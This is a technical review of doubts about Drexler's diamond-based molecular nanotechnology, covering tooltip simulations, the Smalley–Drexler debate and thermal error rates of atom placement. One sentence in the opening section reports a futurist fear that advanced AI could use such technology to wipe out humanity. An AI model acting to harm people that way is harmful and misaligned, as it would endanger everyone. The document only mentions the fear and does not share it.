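# Doubts about Drexler's diamond-based molecular nanotechnology and the error rates of atom-by-atom assembly

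## What did Drexler propose, and what exactly is doubted?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines smaller than a living cell would build products by pressing reactive fragments of molecules onto chosen spots on a workpiece. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet at random in a liquid or gas. Drexler wanted machinery to hold the reacting parts and bring them together, a method called mechanosynthesis. Nobody has built the factory he described, and chemists and physicists have argued for more than thirty years over whether it can be built. Much of the argument is about the error rate, the fraction of placement operations that do not give the intended structure. If the technology worked, it could lead to cheap goods and new weapons. Some futurists also fear that advanced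 AI could use it to wipe out humanity, a fear that Rintamaki (2024) mentions in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* but does not share.

Accounts usually start with the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which he imagined miniature factories. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that designed proteins would open a path to machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) called these machines "assemblers" and described them as small, mobile and able to copy themselves. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, presented the technical case. By 2004 Drexler and his co-author Chris Phoenix were stressing the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic replicators, as the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* records.

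### The factory on paper

The raw material would be small, simple molecules. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, lists natural gas, propane and acetylene on its web page *What is a Nanofactory?*. At the intake, rotors with pockets that fit one kind of molecule would pick it out of the mixture, and a series of these rotors would gradually purify the stream.

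Inside, the feedstock goes onto molecular tools. A molecular tool, or tooltip, is a molecule that a machine can grip at one end and that carries a reactive fragment, perhaps one or two atoms, at the other. The machine brings the tool up to the workpiece, the tool adds its atoms or pulls some off, and the machine withdraws the tool and recharges it. Then it does the same at the next site. *Nanosystems* has two kinds of machine for this work. Molecular mills carry tools and workpieces past each other on belts and rollers, repeating one operation endlessly. Manipulators are programmable arms. Worth (1999), in a review of *Nanosystems*, describes the book's main example as a squat arm about 100 nanometres tall, with four million atoms and more than a hundred moving parts. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

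The arm is squat because every part of a machine above absolute zero jitters, and this thermal noise bends a slender arm further than a thick one. Drexler therefore prioritized stiffness, the force needed to displace a part by a given distance.

The factory also needs sealed walls, pumps and an interior almost free of contaminants, because a fragment reactive enough to bond on contact will bond to a stray molecule of water or oxygen too. That would waste the tool or spoil the build site, the place on the surface where the atoms should go. Proponents usually assume an ultra-high vacuum, though the Nanofactory Collaboration considers an inert fluid conceivable.

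Arms of this size cannot reach across a large product, so small parts go to bigger machines, which join them into bigger parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's illustration of a car that robots assemble from a thousand pieces, each assembled by smaller robots from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down. Ten levels separate the car from molecules. That number is about right, because a thousand blocks joined into a cube make a block ten times as long on each side, and ten such steps lead from a tenth of a nanometre to a metre. In the 1992 design, mills make blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across, manipulators join these into larger parts, and the machines get larger and slower from stage to stage. After roughly an hour, they produce an object of about 1 kg and 20 cm.

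*Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler judged both physically possible and practically realizable. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short review by the American charity evaluator, reprints it. Four items matter most for the dispute:

- positioning of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the 0.154 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond;
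- more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second in each device;
- assembly of a 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours;
- production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds.

The rest of the list includes computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second per watt and components with tensile strengths above 5 × 10^10 pascals. (The book printed gigapascals there, a billion times too much; Drexler told GiveWell that it was a typographical error.)

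A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A device that performs a million operations a second, placing one atom per operation, would place 10^10 atoms in 10,000 seconds. To assemble a kilogram in that time, the factory would need about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once. If each device is an arm of four million carbon atoms, with a mass of about 8 × 10^-20 kg, all of them together would weigh less than half a gram.

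The arms would be built by other arms. An arm working at full speed handles as many atoms as it contains in four seconds, and a factory of about 1 kg that can make all its own parts can make a second factory in about an hour, as Freitas and Merkle point out. In a separate estimate for GiveWell, Drexler calculated that parts spaced a nanometre apart and moving at 10 cm per second would allow 100 million reactions per second at each processing device. He cut this rate a hundredfold to allow for the rest of the system and still got a new metre-scale factory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. If the number of factories doubled every hour, one factory would become about 16 million within a day. The proposal's low cost and most of its danger come from this doubling, without which mechanosynthesis remains a laboratory technique.

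The preferred building material is diamondoid, which Drexler and his followers define as any stiff solid with a dense three-dimensional network of covalent bonds. Chemists use the same word for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, such as adamantane (C₁₀H₁₆). Drexler's sense covers diamond itself, and the Nanofactory Collaboration extends it to carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and sapphire. In the abstract of a talk, *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, Drexler explained that he chose diamondoid structures because they are predictable and stable, and because they allow control of position despite thermal vibration.

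Drexler argued for the quality of the products by contrasting atom-by-atom assembly with ordinary machining. A lathe leaves small inaccuracies in each part, and these add up in the assembled product. Two atoms in a strong, stable solid are either bonded or not, so each operation either succeeds or fails completely, and small deviations cannot accumulate. In a popular account of 1991, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he put the achievable error rate at one in a trillion, a figure based on calculation, not experiment. The argument about accumulation is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the quality of the products depend entirely on the error rate.

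### Bonds, heat, microscopes and simulations

A covalent bond is a pair of electrons that two atoms share. Chemists measure the strength of individual bonds in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt. Breaking a typical single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV, and breaking one between carbon and hydrogen takes about 4.3 eV.

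Heat supplies energy in much smaller portions, typically around kT (Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature), which is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. A group of atoms occasionally collects far more than that by chance, but the probability of collecting an energy E falls off as exp(−E/kT), or tenfold for every additional 0.06 eV at room temperature. Heat at that temperature therefore won't break the bonds in finished diamond. It is more likely to cause errors during the transfer, when a fragment is detaching from the tool and bonding to the surface, because the energy that separates the right outcome from a wrong one may be a small part of the energy of a full bond.

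Experimenters study such transfers with scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface and can image and shift single atoms. The scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) measures an electric current that leaks between tip and surface and drops about tenfold when the gap widens by a tenth of a nanometre. The atomic force microscope (AFM) measures the force on the tip, so it also works on surfaces that do not conduct. Each is a room-sized set-up with one working tip, compared with the proposed 5 × 10^15 arms.

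Where nobody has done the experiment, the evidence comes from two kinds of simulation. The first, density functional theory (DFT), computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms from the density of its electrons. It can model bonds forming and breaking, so it is the standard test for a proposed tool. The Nanofactory Collaboration reports using DFT to analyse 65 reaction sequences and nine tooltips in a three-year project that ended in 2007. DFT requires so much computation that it is limited to some hundreds of atoms, and its approximations commonly cause errors of 0.1 eV or more in energy barriers. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV changes the predicted reaction rate about fiftyfold.

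Molecular dynamics treats atoms as particles that obey Newton's laws. The program calculates the force on each atom, moves all of them forward by about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), and repeats. It can follow a whole gear or bearing, but the usual force formulas cannot describe a breaking bond. It also cannot measure very low error rates. At a million operations per second, each operation lasts a microsecond and takes a billion steps to simulate, so nobody can simulate a trillion operations to count the failures. An error rate of one in a trillion can only be calculated from a formula, and a critic who rejects the formula's assumptions has no reason to accept the result.

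### Other things that go by the same name

Most of what laboratories and companies now call nanotechnology has little to do with Drexler's proposal. The official American definition covers the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, which includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and the microscopes used at that scale. In a later preface to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler contrasts his original vision with the multi-billion-dollar programme that the United States launched in 2001. In 2015 GiveWell found that the federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for that programme, but it found no focused effort towards the kind of factory Drexler had described. He now prefers the term "atomically precise manufacturing", which means roughly the same as the older "molecular manufacturing", according to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015).

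Drexler disowns the idea of a "universal assembler", a machine that could make any object. He told GiveWell that he had used the phrase in a section heading of *Engines of Creation* but had also written there that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. He has since called building "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularization, because the machines would guide molecules and never handle loose atoms. This is fair, but his critics had some basis for their reading, since the same book promised "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He has also retreated only partly. The factory he described to GiveWell would use a short list of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, yet he still expected such systems to make everything modern industry makes and more.

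### Four claims and who denies them

People who argue about whether molecular nanotechnology is possible are often arguing about different claims. The first is that a machine can carry out some chemical reactions by positioning the reactants. The second is that it can build diamond this way. The third, a much larger claim, is that somebody could build a general-purpose factory that copies itself, and the fourth is that this could happen soon. One can accept the first claim and reject the rest, and several critics come close to that position.

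Hardly anyone denies that some positional chemistry works. Researchers could already position single atoms in 1990, when Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 kelvin. Xenon forms no covalent bond with nickel, so this was positioning without chemistry. Rintamaki cites stronger evidence from a 2003 Japanese experiment, in which an AFM tip removed single silicon atoms from a silicon surface at 78 kelvin and deposited others, using only mechanical contact. In a 2011 interview quoted by GiveWell, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham and one of the best-informed sceptics, called this kind of chemistry "demonstrably valid". The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley came closest to denying that it could work, objecting that a tool's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky, but Moriarty thought Smalley had misunderstood the proposal.

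Diamond is a harder case because for decades almost all the evidence came from calculations. Rintamaki finds the mathematics of *Nanosystems* good enough to be interesting, but could name no published experiment that had directly followed up the main theoretical study of diamond-building tools. Experiments in 2026 with carbon dimers (pairs of bonded carbon atoms) have begun to fill that gap. Moriarty objected instead to the leap from diamond to practically all other materials, though he credited Drexler with choosing diamond cleverly, taking the known surface physics into account.

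The flat denials concern the self-copying factory. Smalley wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world", a claim that Freitas and Merkle quote to dispute. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that most scientists believed the self-replicating nano-robot to be impossible. They cited Smalley's argument about fingers, the constant collisions between a small machine and surrounding molecules, and Harvard chemist George Whitesides's doubts about how the machine would manage the energy that each reaction absorbs or releases. Their verdict is the bluntest on record, but its supporting argument is among the least developed, filling only parts of two pages. It also addresses a machine that can make any object by picking atoms out of its environment, so GiveWell was unsure whether the criticism applies to a sealed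 factory with a prepared feedstock.

Other critics make the weaker claim that the case is unproven, which is harder to refute. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the proposal in 2006 and, in the passages that GiveWell reprints, identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds, efficiencies and range of reactions that such systems would eventually reach, and it recommended experiments. Richard Jones, a physicist then at Sheffield, wrote in 2004, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his site Soft Machines, that proponents seriously underestimate surface forces and Brownian motion, especially for devices that work outside a cold vacuum. He later added that machines confined to low temperature and vacuum would have almost no economic importance. Drexler's design partly answers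 this objection, because the factory maintains a vacuum inside sealed walls, but it has no equally easy answer if the reactions turn out to need deep cooling.

Drexler and Phoenix were the optimists about timing among the five people GiveWell interviewed in 2014 and 2015. Both thought ten years might be enough if someone set up a large, well-directed programme. Nobody is known to have done so, and their estimate remains untested. The Nanofactory Collaboration went further and suggested that complex medical nanorobots might arrive "perhaps by the 2020s", which now looks badly wrong. Jones had already called a working fabricator within a decade highly implausible, even if all the underlying science were in hand. In 2014, Moriarty thought probe microscopes might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about thirty years if things went well, but with no way to scale the method up.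 He thought advanced manufacturing before then was extremely unlikely.

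## Can a tool hold a reactive fragment, attach it and let go?

A molecular tool has to hold a fragment that will bond to almost anything it touches, attach it at the build site, and release it. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), argued that no tool could do this reliably enough to build much. He published two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001 and expanded on them in an exchange of letters with Drexler, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The exchange is probably the best-known part of the dispute, but it settled less than either man claimed.

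### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued that five to fifteen atoms around the reaction site move together during a reaction, in a space no more than a nanometre across. To control the outcome, a machine would need a manipulator for each of them, but manipulators are also made of atoms, and that many would not fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom they carry, so the machine would often be unable to release it in the right spot.

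Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while they react, and those bonds hold them in place. A machine that grips one end of a tool can therefore control the positions of the atoms at the other end fairly well. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface and the other on a single tip. They pointed to a 1999 experiment in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used an STM to form a single chemical bond at a chosen place, though Freitas conceded elsewhere that the STM did not do this by mechanical force alone. As a fallback, they suggested that ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk. The machine would then only have to join these larger parts, which leave more room for a grip.

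This reply succeeds against the fat fingers objection because nobody needs to steer each atom separately, just as a person can turn a key without holding every tooth.

The sticky fingers objection is harder to dismiss. Freitas and Merkle answered it with the ribosome, the molecular machine in living cells that joins amino acids into proteins in a programmed order. The ribosome holds its building blocks, bonds them and lets them go, so stickiness can't be a universal barrier. However, Smalley had written that release would "often" be impossible, and one working example doesn't refute that. The ribosome forms one kind of bond, between building blocks that all share the same two linking groups, so it shows that one family of reactions allows clean release. Only calculations or experiments on the reactions that build diamond can show whether they do too.

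### Does precise chemistry need an enzyme in water?

In his open letter, Drexler wrote that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", don't need fingers. Smalley answered that a tool resembling an enzyme can do precise chemistry, but it will need liquid water and can't build anything that water destroys. Biology makes wood, flesh and bone, but not crystals of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley asked to hear about it, since he said this vast field had eluded chemists for centuries.

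Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no living cells. He gave three reasons why positioning the reactants should be enough:

- The machine can hold two reactants in the best alignment while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, which speeds up the reaction much as a catalyst would.
- Chemical groups fixed next to the reactive ones can imitate the effects of a solvent.
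- Molecules that never meet can't react, so positional control prevents most side reactions.

Drexler claimed that with "suitably chosen reactants", such steps could run a million times a second and be as reliable as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose something else to build.

Smalley agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but wrote that it usually won't be the one you want. The arm moves in only a few directions, while the reaction follows a path through a space of many dimensions. He expected the reactions that work reliably this way to make up "a very, very short list".

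A rigid tool can move in six ways, along three axes and around them, so it can set only six of the forty-five coordinates of fifteen atoms. The other thirty-nine have to settle by themselves. The atoms will settle into the intended product if it is the nearest low-energy arrangement and if the energy barriers between it and all the others are too high for thermal motion to overcome. Only some combinations of tool and surface will meet these conditions. Smalley gave no reason to think that none could, and Drexler assumed that enough of them would when he wrote "suitably chosen".

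Smalley overstated his case about water. Biochemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with only traces of water, and industry already makes diamond without any liquid. In chemical vapour deposition, a hot gas of hydrogen and a little methane breaks up, and its fragments add carbon to a surface at 500 to 1,100 °C. Diamond films also grow from carbon dimers in a plasma with little or no hydrogen. Dry chemistry can therefore form the right bonds. But in these processes the fragments arrive at random places in enormous numbers, so they provide no evidence that a tool can put one fragment at one site and withdraw.

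The "short list" may matter less for diamond than Smalley thought, because diamond consists of one element in one repeating pattern. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, proposed nine tools. The three primary ones remove a hydrogen atom, add a hydrogen atom and place a carbon dimer. The chemist Damian Allis, another proponent, wrote in *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006) that no one tooltip could be expected to make every structure. A short list might suffice for diamond parts, but it won't be enough for a machine that makes nearly everything, the idea in *Engines of Creation* that had provoked Smalley.

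Neither Smalley nor Drexler calculated the outcome of a particular reaction in their letters. Smalley had shown that positioning alone doesn't guarantee the product, and Drexler that the fat fingers argument was about a machine nobody had proposed. To get further, somebody had to work out what happens when a specific tool pulls away from a specific surface.

### Which bond breaks

When a tool has pressed its fragment onto a surface, the fragment is bonded to both the tool and the workpiece. Pulling the tool back strains both sets of bonds. If the bonds to the tool break first, the fragment stays where it should. Otherwise it comes away with the tool, and may take part of the surface with it. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) compares the job to laying bricks when the only way to lift a brick is to glue it to your hand.

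Proponents knew this, so their rule for designing tools is that the fragment should bond more strongly to the surface than to the tool. Merkle and Freitas, in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2003), tried to satisfy the rule by replacing some carbon atoms in a small diamond-like cage with silicon or germanium, heavier elements from the same column of the periodic table that form longer and weaker bonds to carbon. The tool would then hold a carbon dimer firmly enough to aim it but loosely enough to leave it behind.

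Weak bonds are also less stiff, so thermal noise shakes the fragment more. Germanium bonds to the dimer more weakly than silicon does, so it releases the dimer more easily but holds it less steadily.

A machine can also weaken its hold on a fragment by the way it moves. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler gave the example of a tool that holds a carbon fragment by a double bond, which consists of a strong sigma bond along the line between the two atoms and a weaker pi bond formed by electrons on either side of that line. The tool inserts the fragment into the workpiece and then twists by 90 degrees, which ends the sideways overlap of the electron orbitals and breaks the pi bond. The final pull then has to break only the sigma bond.

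There is also some experimental evidence that a tip can both remove an atom and put it back. In the Japanese silicon experiment of 2003, the tip could press an atom it had removed back into the same hole, so stickiness did not prevent release. However, silicon on silicon is much easier than carbon on diamond.

### The germanium and silicon tools

The most instructive calculation came from proponents David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle, who in 2004 simulated placing a carbon dimer on bare diamond, a surface without its usual covering of hydrogen atoms. Freitas reproduced the work in a patent, Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*. The team used density functional theory to calculate the energy of three arrangements: the loaded tool apart from the surface, the dimer bonded to both tool and surface, and the empty tool apart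 from a surface that has kept the dimer.

Bringing the loaded tool down released about 3.5 eV with either version, so the dimer would readily bond to the surface. Withdrawing the tool was the difficult step. In the table, the energy needed to leave the dimer behind is the sum of the energy released on contact and the net energy input that Mann and colleagues found for the whole transfer.

| | Silicon tool | Germanium tool |
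|---|---|---|
| Energy released on contact | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw and leave the dimer | 5.38 eV | 4.35 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw with the dimer still on the tool | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Extra cost of leaving the dimer | 1.85 eV | 0.66 eV |
| Simulated withdrawals that left the dimer | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The machine can supply the roughly 5 eV needed for withdrawal by pulling, and titotal's rough estimate of the energy use didn't look prohibitive. The problem is that, for both tools, separation takes the least energy when the dimer comes off the surface again, which returns everything to the starting point. Mann and colleagues had not expected this, and they concluded that their tools were better at removing dimers than at placing them.

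A possible reason is that the dimer seems to have been only partly attached when the tool began to pull. While it was bonded to both the tool and the surface, one of the listed distances between its atoms and the surface was 0.153 nanometres, normal for a carbon–carbon bond in diamond, but another was 0.191 nanometres, about a quarter longer.

They then simulated the withdrawal five times for each tool, and the last row shows the results. One of the five germanium runs succeeded, hence the estimate that this tool works about 20% of the time. Mann and colleagues thought that good enough for a first demonstration but not for fast, reliable manufacturing. The failed runs damaged neither the tool nor the surface, so a machine could try again if it could tell that the dimer was missing. At 20% per attempt, it would need 21 tries to bring the chance of an empty site below 1%.

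The 20% figure is very uncertain, though. With one success in five runs, the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 70%. Each run also lasted only a picosecond (10^-12 seconds). To break a bond in that time, the tool has to move roughly 0.2 nanometres at about 200 metres per second, which is 2,000 times the speed Drexler assumed in his estimate for GiveWell. There is no particular reason to expect a slower pull to give the same result.

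The explanation for the one success is also weak. Mann and colleagues argued that the germanium tool could overcome its energy penalty, which they rounded up to about 1 eV, because the simulated atoms had about 17 eV of internal energy. As titotal remarks, a reviewer should have asked where the 17 eV comes from. A more basic problem is that this energy is spread thinly over the vibrations of all the atoms, and it helps only if enough of it happens to collect in the right bonds. If the outcome depended only on the temperature and the energy difference between the two possibilities, a penalty of 0.66 eV would allow the right one about once in a hundred billion attempts at room temperature. A success rate anywhere near 20% would have to come from the pulling, and five short runs can't show how the pulling would produce it.

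The patent's introduction is more optimistic than these results justify. It cites the same 2004 study as verifying that this class of tool should be useful for placing dimers at room temperature, but the study's conclusions describe the tools as "inefficient at their designated task".

### A later simulation with the opposite result

Two years later the same group reported success in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (Peng, Freitas and colleagues, 2006). They simulated silicon, germanium and tin versions of the tool, again with density functional theory, but this time step by step and on a larger piece of diamond. The germanium tool now left its dimer on the surface both at 80 kelvin and at room temperature (300 kelvin). The silicon tool worked only at 80 kelvin, and the tin tool came out distorted after use. According to Christine's note on the Foresight Institute's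 website, *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the project modelled a surface of 200 atoms and took more than 100,000 hours of processor time.

It seemed "very weird and unlikely" to titotal that a system should end up in the higher-energy state every time. That suspicion is reasonable but not decisive, because a pulling machine does work on the bonds, and the order in which they break depends on the barriers along the way. Those barriers can favour an outcome with higher final energy, as Mann and colleagues had allowed in 2004. The trend from silicon to tin also makes some physical sense, since silicon would grip too tightly and tin too loosely to keep its shape.

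Still, the later result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the two simulations gave conflicting results for the same germanium tool at about the same temperature, and nobody has tested it in a laboratory to find out which is right. These simulations also take so much computing that few runs are practical. Even thirty successes in thirty runs would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. That may justify trying the tool in a laboratory, but it can't establish that the error rate is low enough for a factory.

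Another approach is to design a tool for which the right outcome also has the lower energy. Allis and Drexler attempted this in *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (2005). Their tool, a stiff hydrocarbon called DC10c, binds the dimer through strained bonds, which are easier to break. They calculated that transferring the dimer to graphene-, nanotube- or diamond-like structures would release more than 38 kilocalories per mole, or about 1.65 eV per dimer, and that this was compatible with a failure rate of around 10^-24 per operation at room temperature.

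The design directly addresses the bond-competition problem, and its predicted performance is far better than the germanium tool's. But its failure rate is calculated from the energy difference, and the same kind of reasoning would give the germanium tool almost no chance of working. If Peng and colleagues are right that the germanium tool works anyway, final energies are a poor guide to what happens during a pull. If they are wrong, proponents lose their best simulated placement. The 10^-24 figure also covers only failure to transfer the dimer, not a dimer that lands in the wrong place or a tool damaged before it arrives.

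### Tools that spoil each other

A loaded tool is reactive enough to bond to diamond, so it can also react with other tools. Mann and colleagues looked at two such side reactions. In one, two loaded tools meet dimer to dimer and fuse into a single useless molecule. In the other, the dimer on one tool pulls hydrogen atoms off the body of another, capping the dimer so that it can't bond to the workpiece.

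Accounts of the fusion reaction differ. According to titotal, the calculations showed that fusing is energetically favourable and would ruin the tools. According to the Zyvex Labs patent, the tools are not prone to it. Both can be true if fusion releases energy but must first cross a high barrier, just as paper can burn in air but doesn't until it is lit. There is no such disagreement about hydrogen. The barriers there are low enough for heat to overcome at room temperature, so loose tools in a container would disable one another.

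Mann and colleagues concluded that the machinery must keep active tools apart before and during use. This would be fairly easy in a finished factory, where every tool would sit on its own arm or belt. It would be much harder when making the first tools, because chemists normally make molecules in bulk and let them mix. They would have to make the tools in an inactive form, fix them in place and only then activate them.

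Reloading is slow, too. After each successful placement the tool needs a new dimer, which would come from acetylene, a gas whose molecule is a carbon dimer with a hydrogen atom at each end. The acetylene has to attach to the empty tool, and then other tools have to remove the two hydrogens. By the patent's figures, acetylene would take about 600,000 years to attach by itself to a single silicon tool at room temperature. At 600 kelvin it would take 40 seconds for silicon and about seven minutes for germanium. A few hundred tools reloading at the same time would then be enough for one placement per second. At the million operations per second in Drexler's specification, each working device would need about 40 million silicon tools reloading in the background. A proponent would probably answer that the factory should press the acetylene onto the tool by force, as it does with everything else.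 This might well work, but it adds another reaction that someone has to design and test.

### From simulation to the laboratory

Moriarty raised practical objections that energy calculations would not reveal. In a 2004 debate he called even this simplest dimer placement "practically near-impossible". He asked how an experimenter would find one tool with another to remove the hydrogens. He had also met the "sticky fingers" problem in his own work. His group pushed fullerene molecules across silicon at room temperature, and he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck irreversibly to the tip.

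Moriarty nevertheless joined the Nanofactory Collaboration's project as its experimentalist. His team began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poorly resolved images. A silicon surface is easy to clean by heating, and a damaged tip is easy to repair by pressing it gently into the silicon. Neither method works on diamond, so the team had to move each damaged tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. They gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where they used the tip to flip pairs of surface atoms. This is a form of mechanical switching and does not deposit any atoms on the surface.

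In 2023 titotal could therefore describe research on diamond mechanosynthesis as fairly dead, with not a single dimer deposited. At least the claim about dimers is now out of date. In May 2026 Clarcia, Enright and colleagues reported using mechanosynthesis to place carbon dimers at chosen sites on silicon, though not yet on diamond. Their team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies includes Freitas, Merkle and Allis.

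## How often would thermal motion put an atom in the wrong place?

A tool that releases its fragment cleanly can still release it in the wrong place, because the tool and the arm holding it vibrate constantly at room temperature. A carbon atom that lands one site away from its target is a defect. Drexler's very low error rates depend on a short calculation that estimates how often this would happen.

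### A tool on a spring

An arm that resists bending behaves like a spring. Pushing its tip aside by a distance x takes an energy of ½kₛx², where kₛ is the stiffness. Thermal motion supplies an energy E with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), so the chance of finding the tip a distance x from its target is proportional to exp(−kₛx²/2kT). This is the familiar bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Its variance is

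σ² = kT/kₛ

The spread, σ, is the square root of the variance. The tip is within σ of its target about two thirds of the time.

An ordinary spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would stretch by about a metre under a one-kilogram weight. At 300 kelvin, however, kT is only 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, so an arm of the same stiffness would have a spread of 0.020 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. According to Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, scanning tunnelling microscopes routinely detect displacements of half this spread.

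We can count a placement as failed when the tip strays more than 0.127 nanometres, about half the distance between neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface, because the fragment is then closer to the wrong atom than to the right one. For the 10 N/m arm, this limit is 6.2 spreads away, and the chance of straying past it on either side is about 4 in 10 billion. Doubling the stiffness reduces the spread only to 0.014 nanometres, but the limit is then 8.8 spreads away, and the chance of failure falls by a factor of 400 million, to about 1 in 10^18.

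| Stiffness | Temperature | Tolerance | Spread | Calculated chance of straying too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N/m | 300 K | 0.127 nm | 0.029 nm | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 N/m | 300 K | 0.127 nm | 0.020 nm | 4 in 10 billion |
| 20 N/m | 300 K | 0.127 nm | 0.014 nm | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10 N/m | 350 K | 0.127 nm | 0.022 nm | 8 in a billion |
| 10 N/m | 150 K | 0.127 nm | 0.014 nm | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10 N/m | 300 K | 0.100 nm | 0.020 nm | 9 in 10 million |
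| 10 N/m | 300 K | 0.050 nm | 0.020 nm | 1.4 in 100 |

Stiffness and temperature enter the formula only as a ratio, so cooling the arm to 150 kelvin helps as much as doubling its stiffness. Tolerance matters more, because its square enters the exponent, and it is also the least certain of the three. A designer can calculate an arm's stiffness from its shape and material, but the tolerance depends on the reaction. A fragment might well bond wrongly when it is off by much less than half the distance to the next atom. Treating tolerance as a single distance is also a simplification, because a tool can arrive tilted or twisted. The 2006 simulations of the germanium tool by Peng, Freitas and colleagues included separate limits for displacement and rotation.

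The table also includes displacement along only one line, while a real tip can move in two directions across the surface. The chance of ending up more than a distance d away in any sideways direction is exp(−kₛd²/2kT). For the 10 N/m arm, this gives 3.5 in a billion, eight times the figure in the table, which is a small correction by the standards of this calculation.

An arm is fairly easy to stiffen by making it thicker. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 10 nanometres thick, fixed at one end, has a stiffness of about 1.5 N/m at its tip and would stray too far more than once in a hundred operations. Doubling the thickness makes the rod sixteen times as stiff, about 25 N/m, and reduces the calculated chance of straying too far to around 1 in 10^22. A working arm has joints and hollow parts and would be softer than a solid rod, but the comparison shows how much the arm in *Nanosystems*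 gains from its squat shape.

### The quantum floor

By the formula above, the spread should vanish at absolute zero. It doesn't, because quantum mechanics does not allow a particle to have an exact position and no motion at the same time. The full expression for a mass m on a spring is

σ² = (ħω/2kₛ) coth(ħω/2kT), with ω = √(kₛ/m)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ω is the frequency of vibration in radians per second, and coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. At high temperatures the expression reduces to kT/kₛ. Cooling cannot reduce σ² below ħ/(2√(kₛm)), the value it approaches near absolute zero.

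The floor is higher for lighter objects, so it matters most for single atoms. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* considers one carbon atom (mass 2 × 10^-26 kg) held by a carbon–carbon bond with a stiffness of 440 N/m. The expression above gives this atom a quantum spread of about 0.004 nanometres, slightly more than the 0.003 nanometres expected from thermal motion alone at room temperature. Both are much smaller than the distance between atoms.

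Quantum uncertainty would still spread the position of a single carbon atom on a much softer spring of 10 N/m by 0.011 nanometres, however cold it was, so cooling it much below about 85 kelvin would help little. At room temperature, the chance of the atom straying too far rises from about 4 in 10 billion to about 7 in 10 billion when the quantum correction is included. For an arm of millions of atoms, the correction is negligible. Quantum uncertainty is therefore a poor argument against mechanosynthesis at room temperature, where heat causes most of the motion.

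### The right place but the wrong reaction

A perfectly positioned fragment can still react in the wrong way. It might bond to the surface through one atom when it should use two, or pull a hydrogen atom off a neighbour. If the intended reaction and an unwanted one both start from the same position, the faster one usually wins. The rate of each falls off exponentially with the height of its energy barrier. When the two are otherwise similar, the chance of the wrong outcome is roughly

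exp(−E/kT)

where E is the difference between the two barriers. The same formula applies if the atoms have time to settle into whichever arrangement they prefer, except that E is then the difference between the final energies.

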